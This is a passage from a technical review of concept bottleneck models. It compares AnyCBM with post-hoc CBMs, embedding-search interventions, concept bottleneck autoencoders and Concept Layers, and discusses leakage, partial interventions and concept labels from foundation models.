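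The direct check is to count how often the black box and the module give the same answer, separately for the cases that the black box gets right and wrong. This matters even when their accuracies are as close as 89.7% and 89.8%. If ψ_y received only the correct digit, it would return roughly the average embedding for that digit and correct the black box's scattered mistakes, so the module should be more accurate. It might not be, for at least three reasons. The black box may fail on nearly every example of one digit, which alone would give an error of about 10%. Errors in ψ_c may cancel out the gain. Or ψ_c's scores may carry the black box's individual mistakes through the bottleneck, which would be leakage.

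Whether the module should repeat the black box's mistakes depends on its purpose. To explain the black box, it must repeat them for reasons visible in the concepts, but someone who only wants a model they can correct may be happy for it to disagree when the black box is wrong.

### Checking interventions

Full correction is the simplest test to interpret. It replaces every concept with its true value and compares the resulting task accuracy with that of a separate classifier trained directly on the true concepts. The comparison shows how much of the achievable accuracy the module loses. Parisini and colleagues show why this matters with two CBMs trained on synthetic images of 3D shapes. Both predicted every concept and every label correctly. After full correction, one still scored 100%, while the other, whose training had put less weight on the concepts, fell to about 33%.

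Researchers disagree about what success on this test proves. Espinosa Zarlenga regards leakage as harmless if the model passes. Parisini and colleagues argue that failure reliably indicates leakage but success does not rule it out. Passing may be enough for a developer who only wants corrections to work, but not for someone who intends to read the concepts as the reasons for an answer, because most answers will come from concepts that nobody has corrected.

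Correcting every concept should also give the same accuracy on clean and shifted inputs, provided they contain the same mix of true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that this doesn't hold for models with a side path around the concepts, because the path still carries the corrupted information after the correction. They call this "leakage poisoning". AnyCBM has no such path, so a gap in accuracy would point to a mistake in the implementation.

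In practice, however, people won't check all 112 concepts on every photograph. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of correcting only some concepts. They trained bird models on sets of 50 concepts and corrected these one at a time in 512 random orders. The training already penalised wrong answers given all the true concepts, and full correction did help on average. But in 91.2% of the orders, the model at some point did worse than with no correction. The harm was usually small, but a person who stops at such a point has made the model worse even though every correction was accurate.

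Verghese and colleagues' models had a side path, so the 91.2% does not carry over to AnyCBM. The cause they suggest is that correcting one concept without the others that normally go with it creates a combination the model never saw in training. This could also apply to AnyCBM, because it does not require a side path. For example, ψ_y receives such a combination when someone switches off "three" before switching on "eight". Verghese and colleagues reduced the share of harmful orders to 51.4% by adding a training penalty for each individual correction that increases the task error. An AnyCBM developer could apply the same penalty to ψ_y without changing ψ_c, but this would require task labels.

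The check is to correct concepts in many random orders, plot the accuracy after each step, and report the lowest accuracy as well as the final one. It should include some wrong corrections, since people make mistakes. On the robots, Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with a language model, both right about 80% of the time. The CBM got 42% of the possible benefit from the expert's corrections but only 11% from the language model's, whose mistakes were concentrated on the knees.

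## Choosing between AnyCBM and other ways to add concepts

By May 2024, CBMs no longer required "training a new model from the beginning", although Dominici and colleagues start from the premise that they did. In 2022, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou had turned trained networks into CBMs in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, and they could learn the concepts from a different dataset than the one used to train the network. In 2023, Laguna and colleagues presented a workshop version of *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, which describes a method that lets a person correct concepts inside a trained network.

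The AnyCBM paper cites neither work among its 15 references. It does cite *Label-free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), but only for extracting concepts without labels, whereas Laguna and colleagues class that method as another way of converting trained networks.

AnyCBM is less novel than its abstract suggests. Unlike two earlier methods, it sends every prediction through the concepts and then through the network's original later layers. A post-hoc CBM replaces the layers after the embedding with a new classifier. Laguna and colleagues' method keeps those layers, but the network's ordinary predictions never pass through the concepts.

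### Post-hoc CBMs: a new classifier on concept directions

A post-hoc CBM keeps the trained network up to an embedding f(x), usually the last one before the classifier. For each concept, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran 50 pairs of images through the network and trained a linear classifier to separate the embeddings of images with the concept from those without it. The vector perpendicular to the boundary, c_i, is the concept's direction. A new image's score for that concept is the projection of its embedding onto the direction:

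score_i = ⟨f(x), c_i⟩ / ‖c_i‖²

A new linear classifier then computes the answer from these scores. Its training penalises large weights and pushes many to zero, so a person can see which concepts count towards each class. If there are no concept images, the directions can come from CLIP, a model that places images and matching captions close together in one embedding space. The direction for "stripes" is then CLIP's embedding of the word.

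Accuracy depends on the concept set. For skin lesions, eight concepts from another dataset gave an AUC of 0.947, against 0.963 for the original model. On CIFAR-100, 170 general visual concepts cut accuracy from 0.701 to 0.520, while 527 concepts described in words reached 0.600.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer an optional residual to recover the rest. They freeze the concept classifier, train a second linear classifier on the full embedding, and add the two sets of class scores. With the 170 concepts, this raised CIFAR-100 accuracy to 0.680. The recovery is weak evidence for the concepts, because both parts are linear functions of the same embedding, and so is their sum. The original CIFAR-100 model was also a linear classifier on that embedding, so the hybrid could have come close to its accuracy with any concepts.

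The readable weights let users correct the whole model at once. In a user study, 30 machine learning practitioners and researchers saw the ten concepts that counted most towards a class whose training images were misleading, such as a keyboard class in which every photograph also contained a cat. They removed about four concepts per class in 34 seconds on average, which raised accuracy on normal images of the class from 62% to 72%. Retraining the classifier on normal images raised it to 82%. AnyCBM has no comparable list of weights, because it computes the answer from the concepts using ψ_y and several of the network's own layers.

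Correcting a single image is less straightforward because no projection value obviously means that a concept is present. Koh and colleagues had the same problem with raw scores. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not test such corrections in their main experiments, but Laguna and colleagues did, using their own version of a post-hoc CBM.

### Searching for the nearest embedding

Laguna and colleagues leave the network's predictions alone until someone intervenes. They train a probe q to predict concepts from the embedding z at one layer. When a person supplies corrected concepts c′, an optimiser searches for a new embedding z′ that minimises

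λ · L_c(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

The term L_c is the concept error, which is small when the probe's predictions from z′ match the corrected concepts. The term d is the distance between z′ and the original embedding, and λ sets how much the correction matters compared with staying close. The later layers then compute a new answer from z′.

The distance term preserves detail that AnyCBM's decoder loses by averaging. In the earlier example of three tanager photographs, the decoder gave all of them a score of −1.2 after a wing-colour correction. Suppose a probe detects black wings from the first number of each embedding alone and outputs "absent" once that number falls to 0.5. The nearest suitable embeddings keep each photograph's second number, giving (0.5, 0.4), (0.5, 0.8) and (0.5, 1.2). Subtracting the second number from the first gives scores of 0.1, −0.3 and −0.7, so the first photograph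 is still classified as a scarlet tanager despite the correction.

A correction can thus fail because the later layers rely on something else. In a test on chest X-rays, classifiers had to tell whether an image showed any abnormality, and the concepts were 13 other labels taken from radiologists' reports. Corrections did not improve the untuned classifiers, although they had helped on simpler data such as animal photographs. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the X-ray classifiers did not rely strongly on those concepts. This is useful to know about a black box, but AnyCBM could hide it. Its decoder returns an embedding typical of the corrected code, including any other features that usually accompany the concept, so the answer may change even if the original network ignored the concept itself.

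Their remedy is to fine-tune the later layers to give the right answer from the edited embeddings. The earlier layers stay frozen, so the probe remains valid. They measure "intervenability" as the average drop in task error when someone corrects the concepts. On the X-rays, fine-tuning made corrections more effective than in a CBM trained from scratch. It also raised the AUC before any correction from 0.789 to 0.808. Fine-tuning requires task labels as well as concept labels, but in a synthetic test it still worked with 0.5% of the original validation set.

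Post-hoc CBMs did worse when the concept set was incomplete. On synthetic data with missing concepts, replacing predicted concept values with the true ones made the final predictions worse. On the X-rays, such corrections helped slightly, had no effect or made predictions worse. Laguna and colleagues suspect leakage, and adding a residual did not solve the problem. They did not test AnyCBM, but its answer also depends only on the listed concepts, so an incomplete set probably carries a similar risk.

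### Two later methods with the same shape as AnyCBM

The concept bottleneck autoencoder of Kulkarni and colleagues is close to an AnyCBM whose layers l and q are the same, but it works inside an image generator. An encoder maps an embedding to concepts, a decoder rebuilds the embedding, and the frozen later layers turn it into an image. Three kinds of loss train the module:

- Reconstruction losses compare the rebuilt embedding with the original one, and the image made from it with the original image.
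- A concept loss compares the encoder's output with labels from a classifier or from CLIP.
- Intervention losses change one concept at random, generate the new image, and penalise the module if the labelling model or the encoder does not find the change.

The bottleneck also has 40 unlabelled dimensions for information that the named concepts don't capture. As defined, AnyCBM has no such dimensions and does not include training on edited concepts.

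The intervention losses helped most when the concept labels were poor. Kulkarni and colleagues used a separate classifier to measure how often an intervention added the requested concept to an image that lacked it. With CLIP's labels for face images, the losses raised this rate from 6.5% to 20.6%. With labels from trained classifiers, they raised it only from 38.7% to 40.3%.

Kulkarni and colleagues also tried skipping the decoder and searching for a small change to the embedding that makes the encoder predict the requested concept, much as Laguna and colleagues do. This raised the success rate from 40.3% to 61.7% on faces and from 10.5% to 65.1% on birds. The result is less encouraging for AnyCBM, although image generation is a harder test of a decoder than classification, because every detail of the embedding can show up in the picture. It is still the most direct evidence available that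 a search works better than a learned decoder for interventions.

Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, build a similar detour for language models without any concept labels. They run each concept's name or description through the model's early layers and use the resulting embedding, scaled to length 1, as the concept's direction. If the matrix M has these directions as its rows, an embedding h has the concept scores Mh, and the pseudoinverse M⁺ maps them back:

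h′ = M⁺Mh

Both matrices are fixed. The result h′ contains only the part of h that the concept directions can express. To compensate, Bidusa and Markovitch retrain the later layers to reproduce the original model's embeddings, which took roughly six to eight hours on one GPU. AnyCBM instead learns the decoder and leaves the later layers unchanged.

They tested this on a six-layer sentence encoder with embeddings of 384 numbers, using 100 concepts that a program chose from Wikipedia's category graph. On news classification, accuracy went from 91.6% to 91.8%, and the modified model gave the same answer as the original on 95.6% of the texts. They also attached the classifier trained for the original encoder to the modified one. Accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on news and by about three points on reviews of restaurants and other businesses.

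There is less evidence that the concepts are meaningful. The selected concepts include "Kite festivals" and "Sugar museums". Bidusa and Markovitch did not run a study with people or a comparison with 100 random directions. Their intervention test consists of a few reviews whose classification changed from negative to positive when they turned down the concept "Economy". They also say that AnyCBM uses concepts generated by the language model GPT-3, but Dominici and colleagues used labelled concepts from existing datasets.

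### Which method suits which case

| Method | What stays frozen | Original later layers used? | Labels needed | How a person intervenes | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnyCBM | Whole network | Yes, after layer q | Concepts | Replace a concept and decode | No |
| Post-hoc CBM | Layers up to the embedding | No | Concept examples or descriptions, and task labels | Edit the classifier's weights, or replace a score | Optional |
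| Laguna and colleagues | Whole network, or only the earlier layers if fine-tuned | Yes | Concepts, and task labels for fine-tuning | Search for a nearby embedding | No side path, but the embedding keeps other information |
| Concept bottleneck autoencoder | Whole generator | Yes | Concept labels from another model | Change a concept and decode, or search | 40 unlabelled dimensions |
| Concept Layers | Earlier layers | Yes, after retraining | None for concepts, only their names | Scale a concept score up or down | No |

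For most classifiers with an incomplete concept set, Laguna and colleagues' method is the best one to try first. It doesn't change the network's predictions until someone makes a correction, and Laguna and colleagues tested it on medical images as well as standard benchmarks. Its drawback is that the probe's concepts are not the reasons for the original answer, so someone who wants to read those reasons needs a bottleneck.

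A post-hoc CBM is the easiest bottleneck to read, and it suits a developer who has task labels and does not need the original classifier. It is also the only one of the five methods with a tested way for people to remove a misleading concept from the whole model in one edit.

AnyCBM fits a narrower case, where the developer has a nearly complete set of concepts with labels, cannot retrain the network, and wants the original later layers to compute the answer. Each correction takes only one pass through the decoder and later layers, while Laguna and colleagues' method runs an optimisation to find a nearby embedding. A developer who has already built the AnyCBM module can try both, because ψ_c is a probe and can guide that search. If the search works better, ψ_y may not be worth keeping for corrections.

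The concept bottleneck autoencoder is the natural choice for an image generator, though a developer who only wants to control the images can leave out the decoder. Concept Layers suit a text encoder without concept labels, if the developer can retrain the encoder's later layers.

### Letting another model label the concepts

If a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, can supply concept labels, all the methods that need them take less work. Dominici and colleagues suggest exploring automatic concept extraction with AnyCBM. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole and colleagues, 2026) compares labels from three models with the standard labels on three datasets. The table gives each model's precision and recall, averaged over concepts. Precision is the share of a model's "present" labels that are right, and recall is the share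 of truly present concepts that it finds.

| Labelling model | Simple 3D shapes | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Good labels on one dataset are weak evidence that a model will label another well. Grounding DINO's bird labels are good enough to consider using, but its labels for plain coloured shapes were poor. Debole and colleagues suspect that computer-generated images differ too much from these models' training data.

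Models with poor concepts often still did well on the task. On the shapes, a label-free CBM trained with CLIP's scores had a task F1 score of 0.96 but a concept AUC of only 0.31, while a CBM trained on the true labels scored 0.99 on both. An AUC below 0.5 is worse than guessing and hard to explain, so the gap between the two models is more informative than the exact value. On the faces, most models trained on automatic labels leaked more than the ordinary CBM, but on the birds they leaked less.

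Debole and colleagues conclude that these models are not yet an accurate substitute for expert labels, though they did not test larger models, which may do better. A developer should therefore check automatic labels against a hand-labelled sample before training ψ_c on them.

### Building an interpretable model from the start

*Foundations of Interpretable Models*, a later theoretical paper by Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), gives a stricter standard for judging a retrofit. It defines a model as interpretable to a user if the user can predict what the model will do. More precisely, translating the input into human terms and having the user work out the answer must give the same result as running the model and translating its answer into human terms.

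AnyCBM's definition requires the detour through concepts to give the same result as the black box. A module can meet this requirement perfectly even if the user cannot predict how changing the concepts will affect the answer. A developer could list the model's answers for all 1,024 combinations of the ten digit concepts, but 112 bird concepts have too many combinations to list, so the user would have to understand ψ_y and the layers after it.

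Barbiero and colleagues allow retrofits. They hold that any function is interpretable in principle, and they count probing a trained model as a legitimate way to match its variables to human concepts. But under their blueprint, the step from concepts to answer should be sparse and made of simple parts. The classifier in a post-hoc CBM is much closer to this than AnyCBM's decoder followed by several black-box layers.

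Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, turn this into four conditions: the user can predict the model's outputs, the model keeps only the information the task needs, its concepts mean what the user takes them to mean, and the user can reason about that kind of model. For example, a user who can reason only in linear terms needs a linear model. They reject one group of post-hoc methods, those that score how much each pixel or other raw input contributed to an answer, because these never reduce the input to a smaller set of meaningful variables. AnyCBM does, so the objection does not apply to it, but the condition on the kind of model is a problem for it.

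If people must be able to follow the whole step from concepts to answer, it makes sense to design the model for that from the start or to use a post-hoc CBM without a residual. An AnyCBM whose q is the last layer and whose ψ_y is sparse and linear would also work, but it would give up the original later layers, and keeping those is the main reason to choose AnyCBM.
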